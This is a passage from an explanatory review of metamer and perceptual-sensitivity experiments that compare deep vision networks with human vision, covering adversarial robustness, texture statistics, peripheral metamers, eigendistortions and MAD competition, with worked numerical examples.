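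Feather and colleagues tested this idea on an ordinary AlexNet, adding both of Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to the loss. They tried several strengths for the penalty on extreme pixel values and chose the one that seemed to make the images most recognisable. When the images came out unexpectedly grey, they also made a set with initial steps 16 times as large.

The penalties made the metamers easier for the 20 participants to recognise, but the smoothed metamers were still much harder to recognise than photographs. They were also harder to recognise than metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet, which the program had made without any penalty. Adversarial training must therefore change more than the amount of fine noise in the images.

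### Why robustness isn't enough

A network that becomes harder to fool with adversarial perturbations doesn't necessarily become more human, because people may still not recognise its metamers. A network is robust if it gives the same answer to a photograph and to any image that people can't tell apart from it. Its metamers are images that it can't tell apart from the photograph, and they are recognisable if people give the same answer to them as to the photograph. A network based on the average-colour stage could easily resist small perturbations, since a tiny change to a photograph barely affects its average colour, but it would still treat the bear and the brown square as the same.

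Across 26 visual networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and people's recognition of metamers from the final stage, but most of this came from the gap between two groups. Adversarially trained networks scored high on both measures and the others scored low on both, which produces a strong correlation even if the measures are unrelated within each group. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, which varied a lot on both measures, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant ($P = 0.099$). Robustness is therefore a poor guide to which of these networks has the most recognisable metamers, though with so few networks the result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

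A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet gives more direct evidence. LowpassAlexNet corrects a flaw in how many networks shrink their feature maps, often by keeping only every second value. A row of one-pixel stripes with the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, the same as an all-white row. This error, called *aliasing*, makes the two rows metamers, although anyone who can see the stripes would tell them apart at once. Averaging each pair of neighbours before shrinking the row avoids the error here, because the stripes become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 while the white row still becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. LowpassAlexNet similarly blurs its feature maps before shrinking them.

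The other version, VOneAlexNet, begins with fixed edge filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Its designers added random noise to the filters' responses during training. Both versions were more robust than the original AlexNet, with no measurable difference between them. Yet the 20 participants found LowpassAlexNet's metamers much easier to recognise than VOneAlexNet's at the intermediate stages, and slightly easier at the end. Reducing aliasing therefore removed some invariances that people lack, but left those that arise in the last few stages.

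Nanda and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. They adversarially trained two networks of different design, ResNet18 and VGG16, which then classified 51% and 48% of adversarially perturbed images correctly. People judged 96% of the images synthesised from ResNet18 to be closer to the photograph than to the noise, but only 39% of those from VGG16. The two networks were almost equally robust, so their design must matter as well. It is less clear which features of the design matter. Nanda and colleagues credit ResNet18's shortcuts, which carry signals past some of its layers, but a VGG16 trained on ImageNet did about as well as the networks with shortcuts.

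Networks trained on very large collections cope better with line drawings, silhouettes and blurred or noisy photographs. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between this kind of robustness and metamer recognition (−0.16 and −0.17 on two standard sets of test images). Scores for predicting brain responses also didn't account for most of the differences in metamer recognition between networks.

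Jenelle Feather says of adversarial training in MIT News' *Study*, "We don't really know why it has that effect." Tausani and colleagues offer one clue. They ran their search for extreme invariances on an ordinary and a robust ResNet50 and had 25 people sort the resulting images into 12 categories. When the search maximised the images' difference from the reference in pixels, people recognised the robust network's images better than the ordinary network's, as Feather and colleagues would predict. When it maximised the difference at deeper stages, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's easier, so the robust network lost much of its advantage.

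These images are not strictly metamers, and the generator may have made some of them look natural regardless of the network. But the program used the same generator throughout, so the generator alone can't explain why the robust network's images got worse. Together with the hostile searches of Nanda and colleagues, this suggests that robust networks still have many invariances that people lack. A search that starts from noise and only matches the responses is less likely to find them.

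### Invariances peculiar to one network

If all networks made the same mistake, it might come from the task or the photographs they learned from. To test whether they did, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other visual networks in the study. The other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet50, much as people did, and were no better at recognising metamers from the self-supervised networks.

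Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have *idiosyncratic invariances*, meaning that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks and people do not. All networks that learn to recognise bears must ignore some things, such as the direction of the light, but the training photographs leave much else undetermined. If two patterns of static never occur in the photographs, training does not determine whether a network should respond to them in the same way, and different networks come to respond differently. This explains why networks can agree so well on photographs and still fail to recognise one another's metamers.

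Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks much better than those of ordinary ones. This suggests that the training removes some of a network's peculiarities. If it had instead replaced them with peculiarities that people happen to share, people would recognise the metamers better, but there would be no reason to expect other networks to do so too. Reducing aliasing had a similar effect at the intermediate stages. Because these changes help, Feather and colleagues argue that such peculiarities are not an inevitable result of being able to recognise things, although nobody can yet synthesise metamers from one person's brain and show them to another.

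Across 219 stages of the visual networks, the metamers that people recognised well were generally those that other networks recognised well. Researchers can therefore save time by using a group of networks to screen a new network's metamers and testing people only on the cases that look interesting.

### Matching several networks at once

If these images are hard to recognise because of peculiarities in individual networks, an image that several networks treat as equivalent to the photograph should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program adjusts the image for ten steps to match one network's responses, then for ten steps to match the next network's, and cycles through the group for 40,000 steps. A pattern that has little effect on one network's responses will usually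 change another's, and correcting that change moves the image back towards the photograph.

They made these *ensemble metamers* from groups of three or four networks, at stages 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network. Images from the groups of convolutional networks, both ordinary and robust, still resembled the photographs at the late stage. Images from the ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. Images from the robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them.

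Lukas and colleagues measured recognition using about 25 networks that were not used to make the images. On average, these networks gave the expected label to 42% of the late-stage images, whereas most earlier experiments had scored below 20%. In another test with 100 random groups of two to ten networks, matched at the middle stage, the average was 75%. Robust networks tended to raise a group's score.

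The improvement fits the idea of idiosyncratic invariances, but it could also arise because four networks together record more about a photograph than one does. In the two-pixel example, (6, −2) is a metamer of (3, 1) for a stage that adds the pixels, and (5, 3) is a metamer for a stage that subtracts the second from the first. Only (3, 1) satisfies both stages, because the sum and difference together determine both pixels, yet neither stage has become any more like human vision. An ensemble metamer may likewise be recognisable because little information is missing, and not because the networks share the invariances of human vision.

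Lukas and colleagues also had no human participants. They call some of the images human-like based on the networks' labels, nine automatic measures of image quality and their own inspection. Using networks as stand-ins for people is reasonable for metamers made from a single network, because Feather and colleagues found that networks and people agree on those. It is riskier for ensemble metamers, because the networks doing the scoring may share biases with the networks that made the images, and so overestimate how well people would recognise them. Networks could also underestimate this, since the robust transformers' images scored badly but looked natural, and people might well recognise them.

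## Can people tell apart images that a model treats as identical?

People may recognise a metamer even when it looks quite unlike the original, so a stricter test is whether they can see any difference between the two, as in colour matching. Vision scientists applied this standard to images long before deep networks were common, mostly with models of visual texture, the look of surfaces such as gravel, fur or woven cloth.

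### What a texture model keeps

Two patches of gravel can look alike even though their stones lie in different places. Julesz proposed that people perceive texture through correlations between local features. Building on this idea, a *summary-statistic model* measures features such as edges at every position but keeps only totals or averages over a region, discarding the positions.

The version that Gatys and colleagues built from a convolutional network uses the *Gram matrix*. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, each entry of the matrix is

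$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Suppose a stage has one filter for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, and the image has three positions. The vertical filter's responses are 1, 0 and 2, and the horizontal filter's are 0, 3 and 1. Then $G_{11} = 1 + 0 + 4 = 5$, $G_{22} = 0 + 9 + 1 = 10$ and $G_{12} = 0 + 0 + 2 = 2$. If everything at the third position moves to the front, the vertical filter's responses become 2, 1 and 0 and the horizontal filter's become 1, 0 and 3, but the three totals stay the same. If only the horizontal edges move this way, $G_{12}$ rises to 7. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur.

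According to *Beyond Bouma's window*, textures synthesised by matching Gram matrices at several stages are often indistinguishable from the original. Copies of other kinds of image match less well. In *Textures vs Non-Textures*, eight observers judged photographs and copies made with Portilla and Simoncelli's older statistics. The more often they called a photograph a texture, the more often they found its copy sufficiently similar (a correlation of 0.92). Such copies can rearrange the parts of an image, which changes the look of a street scene far more than that of gravel.

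### Testing for any visible difference

In an *ABX task*, the participant sees image A, then image B, then an image X that is identical to one of them, and says which one it matches. A participant who guesses will be right half the time. In the strict version of the odd-one-out task, two of the three images are identical and the participant picks the other. Both tasks have a correct answer, whereas picking the odd one out of three different photographs does not.

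If people do no better than chance at telling two images apart, the images are metamers for them under those viewing conditions. The conditions matter because two images that look the same in the corner of the eye may look obviously different when viewed directly. Experimenters therefore often show each image for only 200 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement.

### Metamers in peripheral vision

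The best-known experiment of this kind, by Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli in 2011, concerned vision away from the centre of gaze. A neuron in the visual cortex responds to only part of the scene, called its receptive field. Receptive fields are larger farther from the centre of gaze, and their size increases faster with distance in later visual areas. Freeman and Simoncelli's model computed texture statistics within overlapping regions whose size increases with distance in the same way. The *scale factor* is the ratio of a region's diameter to its distance from the centre of gaze. With a scale factor of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the centre is 5 degrees wide.

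A larger scale factor discards more information. Freeman and Simoncelli found that the *critical scale*, the largest at which people could not tell the synthesised images apart, was about 0.5. This matches the scaling of receptive fields in V2, the second area of the visual cortex. It also matches Bouma's law, a rule of thumb that objects in peripheral vision become hard to identify when others lie within about half their distance from the centre of gaze. The experiment seemed to show which brain area discards the information, and other researchers took it to explain what peripheral vision is like.

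But the participants had only compared synthesised images with each other. They never saw the original photographs.

### Why the original must be in the comparison

If human vision discards everything that a model discards, the original and all its metamers should look the same. Comparing two synthesised images with each other tests only a small part of this prediction, because they may share faults that the original lacks. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Two patches of random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as a landscape are hard to tell apart, but nobody would mistake either for the landscape.

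In the two-pixel example, the stage adds the pixels and the reference is (3, 1). The program turns the starting images (0, 0) and (0.2, −0.2) into (2, 2) and (2.2, 1.8). An observer who notices only pixel differences of 0.5 or more cannot tell these two results apart but can tell either from the reference.

Wallis and colleagues tested Freeman and Simoncelli's model with eight observers and the odd-one-out task. They used ten texture-like photographs, dominated by textures such as leaves or gravel, and ten scene-like ones, dominated by objects, long edges and boundaries. At a scale factor of 0.5, every observer could tell originals from synthesised versions. The critical scale was 0.36 for the texture-like photographs and 0.22 for the scene-like ones. The 0.22 is extrapolated, because the smallest scale they could synthesise was 0.25, which took about 35 hours per image. When observers compared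 two synthesised images, the critical scales were 0.37 and 0.28. Including the original in the comparison therefore lowered the critical scale more for scenes than for textures.

A model with fixed regions has to work for every photograph, so its regions must be small enough for the hardest ones. With regions the size of V2's receptive fields, the model discards information that people can see. The regions would have to be at least as small as the receptive fields of V1, the primary visual cortex, but the synthesised image would then be so close to the original that people's failure to tell them apart would reveal little about what later areas discard. Texture statistics don't explain how a scene looks, though they may still describe how V2 neurons respond, and Wallis and colleagues cite recordings that support this.

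The synthesis program matched scene-like photographs less closely than textures, which could have made the synthesised scenes easier to tell from their originals. But the gap between scenes and textures remained after Wallis and colleagues removed the four worst matches. A model built on features from VGG-19, a convolutional network, failed in the same way. In another experiment, four observers looked for a patch of an image that the program had turned into texture. They did little better than chance when the patch lay on something like grass, even if it was nearly 5 degrees in radius, but readily saw most patches that broke up objects or edges. Wallis and colleagues suspect that the visual system groups edges into objects and surfaces, which none of these models do, though the experiments don't test this directly.

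The starting image also matters, as Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, found with simpler models. One averages only brightness within each region. The other also averages energy, roughly the amount of contrast at each orientation and level of detail. For the energy model, the critical scale varied almost fourfold with the comparison and the starting image:

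| Images compared | Synthesis started from | Critical scale |
|---|---|---|
| Original and synthesised | Noise | 0.065 |
| Original and synthesised | Another photograph | 0.068 |
| Two synthesised | Other photographs | 0.114 |
| Two synthesised | Noise | 0.252 |

The figures for synthesis from photographs come from one participant, who was also an author, but the pattern fits the two-pixel example. Two different photographs leave different traces in the finished images, much as (5, −3) led to (6, −2), and those traces help the observer tell the images apart. Noise leaves traces that look much the same every time, so they help less.

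Wallis and colleagues found that the critical scale depended on the content of the photograph, but in Broderick and colleagues' experiments it hardly did. Their photographs differed instead in how easy the task became above that scale. For a picture of a llama with a cloud-like texture, accuracy with the energy model stayed below about 60% even with very large regions. The two studies used different statistics, so it isn't clear whether the dependence on content is general.

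### Textures in convolutional networks and transformers

Gram matrices can be used to make convincing textures without grouping textures as people do. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, took 5,640 photographs that people had assigned to 47 categories, such as "striped" and "scaly". For each of 12 convolutional networks, they grouped the photographs by how similar their Gram matrices were, then measured how much a photograph's group reveals about its category. Groups that matched the categories perfectly would give about 5.5 bits of information, but the best network's groups gave only about 2.7.

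Networks that did better on this measure were no better on Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts brain responses and human object recognition (a correlation of −0.13, $P = 0.68$), though twelve networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The study relied on existing category labels, so it did not test whether people could see a difference between two images.

De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, collected new judgements from 51 people. They made three synthetic versions of each texture. The simplest was a black-and-white pattern that kept one statistic of tiny blocks of pixels. The other two came from Portilla and Simoncelli's method and from Gatys's method with VGG-19. Participants saw three patches for 200 milliseconds, two of one kind and one of another, and picked the odd one out. They could usually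 separate the simple patterns from the rest but often confused the other two versions with each other and with the photographs. All three patches differed in detail, so the task measured how different the kinds look, not whether people can tell a copy from its own original.

For each network, they then measured whether textures with similar representations in one version also had similar representations in another. This measure predicted people's accuracy well for three vision transformers, with correlation strengths of 0.94 to 0.96. For VGG-19, the correlation strength was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that transformers may be better models of human texture perception, probably because of their architecture.

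That conclusion is premature. Each correlation rests on just six pairs of texture types, and three of those pairs include the simple patterns that both people and transformers separate from the other types. The gap between those three pairs and the rest may account for most of the correlation, as a similar gap did with robustness and metamer recognition. VGG-19 was also the only convolutional network tested. A more serious problem is that the study describes averaging the transformers' responses over all positions in the image but mentions no such step for VGG-19. Texture synthesis moves features around, so averaging could make the responses to a texture and its copy similar in either kind of network. Gatys's program used VGG-19 to match the Gram matrices of its textures to those of the originals, so the two sets should be close in that network.

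### Changing an image until someone notices

The experiments above all start from a model's metamers and test whether people can tell them apart. MAME, short for multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, instead changes a photograph until people notice the difference. To choose the kinds of change, Kamao and colleagues computed Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs at an early, a middle and a late stage of a robust ResNet50. They then used independent component analysis, a statistical method, to find directions in which the matrices vary independently, and kept three directions for each stage. To move along a direction, they used gradient descent to alter the photograph until that one component had risen or fallen by a set amount.

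Eight people did an ABX task while the program made new images between trials. The images were 4 degrees wide and appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of gaze. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after any mistake. This procedure settles at the size of change where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%. If $p$ is the chance of one correct answer, then $p^2 = 0.5$, so $p$ is about 70.7%. Kamao and colleagues defined the discrimination threshold as the size of change that gives this accuracy.

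At 4 degrees from the centre, the average thresholds were 50.7 for the early stage, 0.51 for the middle stage and 0.17 for the late stage, measured in standard deviations of each component across the 1,000 photographs. Kamao and colleagues reason that even a tiny step changes the network's Gram matrix, so the altered image is no longer a metamer for the network. If people notice only after a large step, many images look the same to them but differ for the network. They conclude that the network matches human vision less well at its early stage than at its later stages.

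### Do the two tests contradict each other?

Feather and colleagues found the opposite order, with recognisable metamers at early stages and unrecognisable ones at late stages. Much of the conflict disappears because the experiments test for opposite errors, so both results can be true of the same network. The recognition test reveals differences that the network discards but people need, while MAME reveals differences that the network responds to but people miss. A stage that simply copied the image would pass the recognition test, yet it would respond to changes far too faint for anyone to see. A late stage may discard the outline of a bear and still respond mostly to changes that people notice.

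The stricter task alone doesn't explain the order, since people can use any visible difference at every stage. Where the images appeared may matter more. Peripheral vision is poor at fine detail, and the network's first filters are only seven pixels wide and, as Kamao and colleagues note, lack coarse detail. Between 4 and 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, the early and middle thresholds rose by about 40% and the late one by about 12%, though no two positions differed significantly. Showing the images at the centre might therefore narrow the gap between early and late stages.

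The values 50.7 and 0.17 are also not on a common scale, because the three directions account for different shares of the variation in the Gram matrices at different stages. Kamao and colleagues recognised this and measured how far the just-noticeable images differed from the originals in contrast and on three standard measures of image similarity. The early-stage images differed most on all four, so the difference in scale doesn't fully explain the result. But these measures show how visible a change is, not how strongly the network responds to it. Any step at any stage changes the network's responses, so a fair comparison also needs to account for the network's sensitivity, for example by using it to predict thresholds.

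The choice of features also affects the comparison. At the early stage, the Gram matrix combines responses from many positions and discards their layout. The late stage has already averaged over positions, so its Gram matrix only multiplies together one response per filter and discards no further layout. The experiment therefore varies both the depth of the stage and how much the Gram matrix leaves out. Kamao and colleagues add that sensitivity to early features may depend more on the individual image, in which case directions derived from many photographs would suit early stages less well.

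The good result at the late stage also does not hold for every network. In a supplementary comparison, Kamao and colleagues applied the same shifts to an ordinary ResNet50 and to one trained on Stylized ImageNet. At the later stages, neither produced a clear change in the image. The experiment shows that eight people tolerated large changes in certain early-stage statistics of one robust network, but it is much weaker evidence that early stages in general match human vision less well than late ones.

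### Scenes rebuilt from a few glances

Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, use the word "metamer" more loosely. Their system, MetamerGen, is designed to produce a scene that matches what a person has taken in after looking around. A vision transformer extracts detailed information about the spots where the viewer's eyes rested, along with information from a blurred version of the whole picture. A diffusion model then generates a scene from both, filling in whatever they leave out.

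In the main experiment, 45 people looked at photographs while a camera tracked their eyes. Each photograph disappeared after one to ten fixations (the pauses between eye movements). Five seconds later, a second image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer said whether it was the same as the first. Viewers answered "same" to 29.4% of the generated scenes. Generating scenes from random spots instead of where viewers had looked made little difference. Another 12 people saw these scenes and answered "same" 27.7% of the time, which was not significantly different.

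In a second experiment, ten people saw scenes generated from both kinds of information or from only one. They accepted 45.8% of the scenes made from the blurred picture alone but only 8.4% of those made from the fixated spots alone, so the overall layout mattered much more than the details. They accepted 54.5% of the scenes made from both, almost twice the rate in the main experiment, although the same system generated them. Raina and colleagues think the obviously wrong scenes made the others seem closer to the originals, so viewers became more willing to answer "same".

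Such a shift shows that the rate depends on what people count as "same" as well as on what they can see. An ABX task largely avoids this problem because participants must pick the matching image, however small the difference seems. Because of the five-second delay, viewers also had to compare the second image with a memory, so some of the scenes they accepted might look plainly different from the originals side by side.

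Raina and colleagues report that the best predictor of a "same" answer was similarity in meaning and overall appearance, measured by a network trained on human similarity judgements. Pixel-by-pixel similarity made no difference. But their best combination of eight measures explained only about 4% of the variation in answers.

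## Do networks and people agree on which small changes are visible?

Kamao and colleagues did not measure how strongly a network responds to a small change, but such measurements can be used to predict how visible the change will be to people. If a faint pattern added to a photograph changes the network's responses a lot, people should notice it easily. If the responses barely change, the pattern should have to be much stronger before people notice it. Experimenters can test these predictions by increasing the strength of each pattern until people start to see it.

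### From responses to thresholds

For a small enough change, almost any network behaves as if its responses rose and fell in straight lines. If $f(x)$ is the list of responses to an image $x$, and the program adds an amount $\alpha$ of a pattern $v$, then

$$f(x + \alpha v) \approx f(x) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the *Jacobian*, a table with one row for each response and one column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that response rises as that pixel gets brighter. To compare patterns fairly, researchers scale each one to unit length, so that its squared pixel values add up to 1.

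Whether a shift is detectable depends on noise. Neurons respond slightly differently each time the same image appears, so a viewer can detect a change only if it stands out from that variation. Most networks have no such noise, so researchers assume some, usually the same amount on every response and independent from one response to the next. The squared sensitivity $d^2$ to a pattern and the predicted discrimination threshold $T$ are then

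$$d(v)^2 = v^\top J^\top J\, v, \qquad T(v) = \frac{c}{d(v)}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the noise level and the difficulty of the task. Since its value is unknown, only the ratio between two thresholds tests the network. Under this noise assumption, $J^\top J$ is proportional to the *Fisher information matrix*, a standard statistical measure of how well noisy responses distinguish slightly different inputs.

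Suppose an image has two pixels and a stage has two responses, $3x_1$ and $x_2$. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sensitivity is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so a change to the second pixel must be three times as large to be seen. A change spread equally over both has a squared sensitivity of $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$, so its threshold lies between the other two.

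Suppose that people need the second change to be only 1.2 times as large as the first. The network correctly predicts which change is easier to see, but its ratio is far too large. If people can just see a change of 1 in the first pixel, and the experimenter sets $c$ to match, the predicted threshold for the second pixel is 3 while the real one is 1.2. People would easily see a change of 2 in the second pixel, which the network predicts to be invisible.

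A small change that turns an image into a metamer is the extreme case. Sensitivity to that change is zero, so the predicted threshold is infinite.

### The most and least visible changes

Nobody can measure thresholds for every possible pattern, so in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested only the two that a model predicts to be the most and least visible on a given photograph. These *eigendistortions* are eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, which the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue $\lambda$, and the predicted threshold is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

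The matrix $J^\top J$ is usually too large to store, but a program can multiply it by a pattern without writing it out. To find the most visible pattern, the program starts with random noise, multiplies it by the matrix, rescales the result to unit length and repeats. In the two-pixel example, without rescaling, (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1), so the pattern soon lies almost entirely in the first pixel. To find the least visible pattern, the program subtracts the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal and repeats the process. The diagonal entries 9 and 1 become 0 and −8, so multiplying leaves only the second pixel nonzero.

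In the experiment, participants saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and said which looked more distorted. The threshold was the amount of distortion at which they were right 75% of the time. Berardino and colleagues used six photographs and scored each model by the logarithm of the ratio between people's thresholds for the patterns it predicted to be least and most visible, averaged over photographs and participants. For the invented viewers above, the score would be $\ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$. A high score means that the model's two patterns differ a lot in visibility to people, but it doesn't show that the model predicted the size of the difference correctly.

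They first tested six stages of VGG16, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, with ten participants. Early stages matched people better than deep ones did. The patterns that each stage predicted would be most visible became easier to see with depth, but so, in general, did those it predicted would be least visible. People could detect changes to which the deep stages hardly responded. This fits the recognition experiments with metamers, where deep stages also discarded information that people use. Kamao and colleagues found the reverse order, but they used a robust network, texture statistics and images away from the centre of gaze.

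VGG16 never learned to predict visibility, so it may have failed for lack of suitable training. Berardino and colleagues therefore fitted another set of models to a database of human ratings of distorted photographs. One was an ordinary four-layer convolutional network. Another, VGG-IQA, combined the layers of VGG16 with adjustable weights. The rest imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. All of them could be checked against ratings left out of the fitting:

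| Model | Main ingredients | Correlation with left-out ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Four layers, 436,908 adjustable numbers | 0.86 |
| VGG-IQA | VGG16 with 13 adjustable weights | 0.84 |
| On-Off | Two channels, brightness and contrast gain control | 0.82 |
| LGG | One channel, brightness and contrast gain control | 0.83 |
| LG | One channel, brightness gain control | 0.74 |
| LN | One channel, no gain control | 0.66 |

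The convolutional network correlated best with the ratings. When 19 participants judged the eigendistortions, however, all three models with gain control did significantly better than the convolutional network, VGG-IQA and every stage of VGG16. This included LG, whose correlation with the ratings was much lower than the convolutional network's. The convolutional network and VGG-IQA also did somewhat worse than the early stages of VGG16, which had not been trained on any ratings.

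*Gain control* means dividing a response by the average brightness or contrast nearby. A brightness difference of 5 therefore produces a larger response on a background of 10 than on a background of 100. Contrast gain control similarly reduces the response to a faint pattern on gravel, which people find harder to see than the same pattern on clear sky. The On-Off model has gain control built in and only 12 adjustable numbers, so fitting could change its details but not its basic design. The convolutional network could fit the database in ways that did not carry over to new distortions.

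Berardino and colleagues give this explanation, and the results for the reduced models support it, because adding components improved the predictions. The comparison covers only six photographs and two families of convolutional network, none of them adversarially trained, so it doesn't show that simple models of early vision beat deep networks in general.

### Holding one score fixed

Eigendistortions test one model at a time. To compare two models, an experimenter can look for images on which their predictions conflict. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, illustrate this with a light square on a darker background. One model equates perceived contrast with the difference in brightness between the square and its background, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. A square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a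 square of 110 on a background of 100 both differ from their backgrounds by 10, so the first model predicts equal contrast, while the second predicts contrasts of 1 and 0.1. If one square clearly stands out more, the first model is wrong.

The experimenter then swaps the models' roles. A square of 20 on a background of 10 and one of 200 on a background of 100 have the same contrast under the second model, but differences of 10 and 100 under the first. The better model is the one whose supposedly equal pairs are harder for people to tell apart.

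Wang and Simoncelli applied this to two measures of how bad a distorted photograph looks next to the original. *Mean squared error* (MSE) averages the squared pixel differences. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares small patches. Leaving out two constants that keep the denominators away from zero, its value for patches $x$ and $y$ is

$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{2\mu_x \mu_y}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

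where $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two patches. Identical patches score 1. Take a patch with average brightness 100 and variance 400. Brightening every pixel by 10 gives an MSE of 100 and an SSIM above 0.99. Random noise with a variance of 100 gives the same MSE but an SSIM of about 0.89.

The program starts from a photograph with added noise. To raise SSIM at a fixed MSE, it takes the gradient of SSIM, removes the part that would change MSE, and steps along what remains. For example, suppose the model to be held fixed computes $x_1 + x_2$, with gradient (1, 1), and the model to be raised computes $x_1$, with gradient (1, 0). Subtracting half of (1, 1) from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), a step that raises $x_1$ and keeps the sum constant. The surfaces of constant MSE and SSIM are curved, so the program also makes a small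 correction after each step.

Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images made from ten photographs at ten noise levels. They saw each pair next to the original, with no time limit, and picked the image they thought had higher quality. At low noise levels, their choices were at chance. At medium and high levels, they chose much more consistently between images with equal MSE than between images with equal SSIM, so SSIM matched their judgements better than MSE did.

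At the highest noise levels, however, both images in the pairs with equal SSIM had obvious faults of different kinds, and participants disagreed about which fault was worse. An average near 50% in this task can therefore mean either that two images look the same or that opinions differ. An ABX task would distinguish these cases.

Wang and Simoncelli point out that the competition can show that a model is wrong but can't prove one right. Both models may fail, and the program may stop before it reaches the most revealing images, so only a pair that people can tell apart is decisive.

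When the changes are small and MSE is held fixed, the competition is much the same as the eigendistortion test. Malo and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Vision Models obtained via Maximum Differentiation*, show that the program then simply puts noise into the patterns with the highest or lowest eigenvalues. For their two-stage models, this shortcut gave nearly the same images as the full search even when the typical pixel error was about 14 of the 255 brightness steps. They also used the method to build models. Two observers repeatedly looked at six pairs of images made with different settings of a model and chose the pair that differed most in quality, and the program kept that setting. The resulting models agreed well with a large set of ratings not used in the tuning.

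The main attraction of MAD is that it needs so few measurements. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* contrasts the thousands of measurements in a conventional comparison of models with the single visual comparison in MAD. A variant that takes less work selects existing images instead of synthesising new ones. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma et al. searched 94,880 distorted photographs for the pairs on which 16 quality models disagreed most. Such pairs are less likely than synthesised ones to look bizarre, but the search can find only failures that involve distortions already in the collection. Controversial stimuli extend the same principle from quality scores to object classification.

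### Separating many networks with two changes

With more than two models, testing every pair soon takes too many images. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, look instead for one pair of patterns that separates the whole set. For each model $n$, they compare its sensitivities to two patterns $u$ and $v$ by taking

$$r_n = \log \frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}$$

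The program adjusts $u$ and $v$ by gradient ascent to maximise the variance of $r_n$ across the models. Because $r_n$ is a ratio, it is not higher just because a model has larger responses throughout.

Suppose model A has the responses $(3x_1, x_2)$ from before, B has $(x_1, 3x_2)$ and C has $(x_1, x_2)$. If $u$ changes only the first pixel and $v$ only the second, $r_n$ is 1.10 for A, −1.10 for B and 0 for C. The invented viewers' value for this pair is $\ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$, which is closest to C's. If $u$ instead brightens both pixels and $v$ brightens one and darkens the other, $r_n$ is 0 for all three models, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

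Comparing sixteen models would take 32 eigendistortions per photograph, two for each model. The principal distortions method starts with two patterns for the whole set. The experimenter can then drop the models that match people's responses least and compute a new pair for the rest. If each round eliminates half the models, eight patterns are enough to get down to one.

Feather and colleagues applied the method to several stages of AlexNet and ResNet50, using 100 photographs. It consistently separated the two designs, with AlexNet relatively more sensitive to changes in detailed parts of the picture and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas such as plain backgrounds. The same difference appeared across three separately trained copies of each network, and in networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, the photographs with misleading textures. But when they compared ordinary networks with adversarially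 trained ones, the patterns separated the networks by training instead of design. Most stages of the ordinary networks were relatively more sensitive to unstructured noise, and most stages of the adversarially trained ones to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

This agrees with the metamer experiments, in which adversarial training made a clear difference but training on Stylized ImageNet did not. The method also distinguished between two newer designs, the convolutional EfficientNet and a vision transformer. The pattern that suited the transformer contained a visible grid, which matched the square patches the transformer cuts its input into.

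Feather and colleagues did not measure human thresholds for these patterns, so none of this establishes which network is more like a person. People generally find faint changes easier to see on smooth backgrounds, which might suggest that ResNet50 is more like a person than AlexNet is, but the two patterns differ in more than their location.

The closest thing to a human test is an informal one using the four models of early vision from Berardino and colleagues. For each model, Feather and colleagues scaled the two patterns until the model was equally sensitive to both. If the model matched human vision, the patterns would look equally strong to people. For LG, one pattern was obvious and the other invisible, and for LGG the reverse was true. For the full On-Off model and for LN, both were visible. Yet LN, which has no gain control, did worst of the four when tested with eigendistortions.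 This is possible because one pair of patterns tests only one ratio of sensitivities, and a model can get that ratio nearly right while getting others wrong.

### What the predictions leave out

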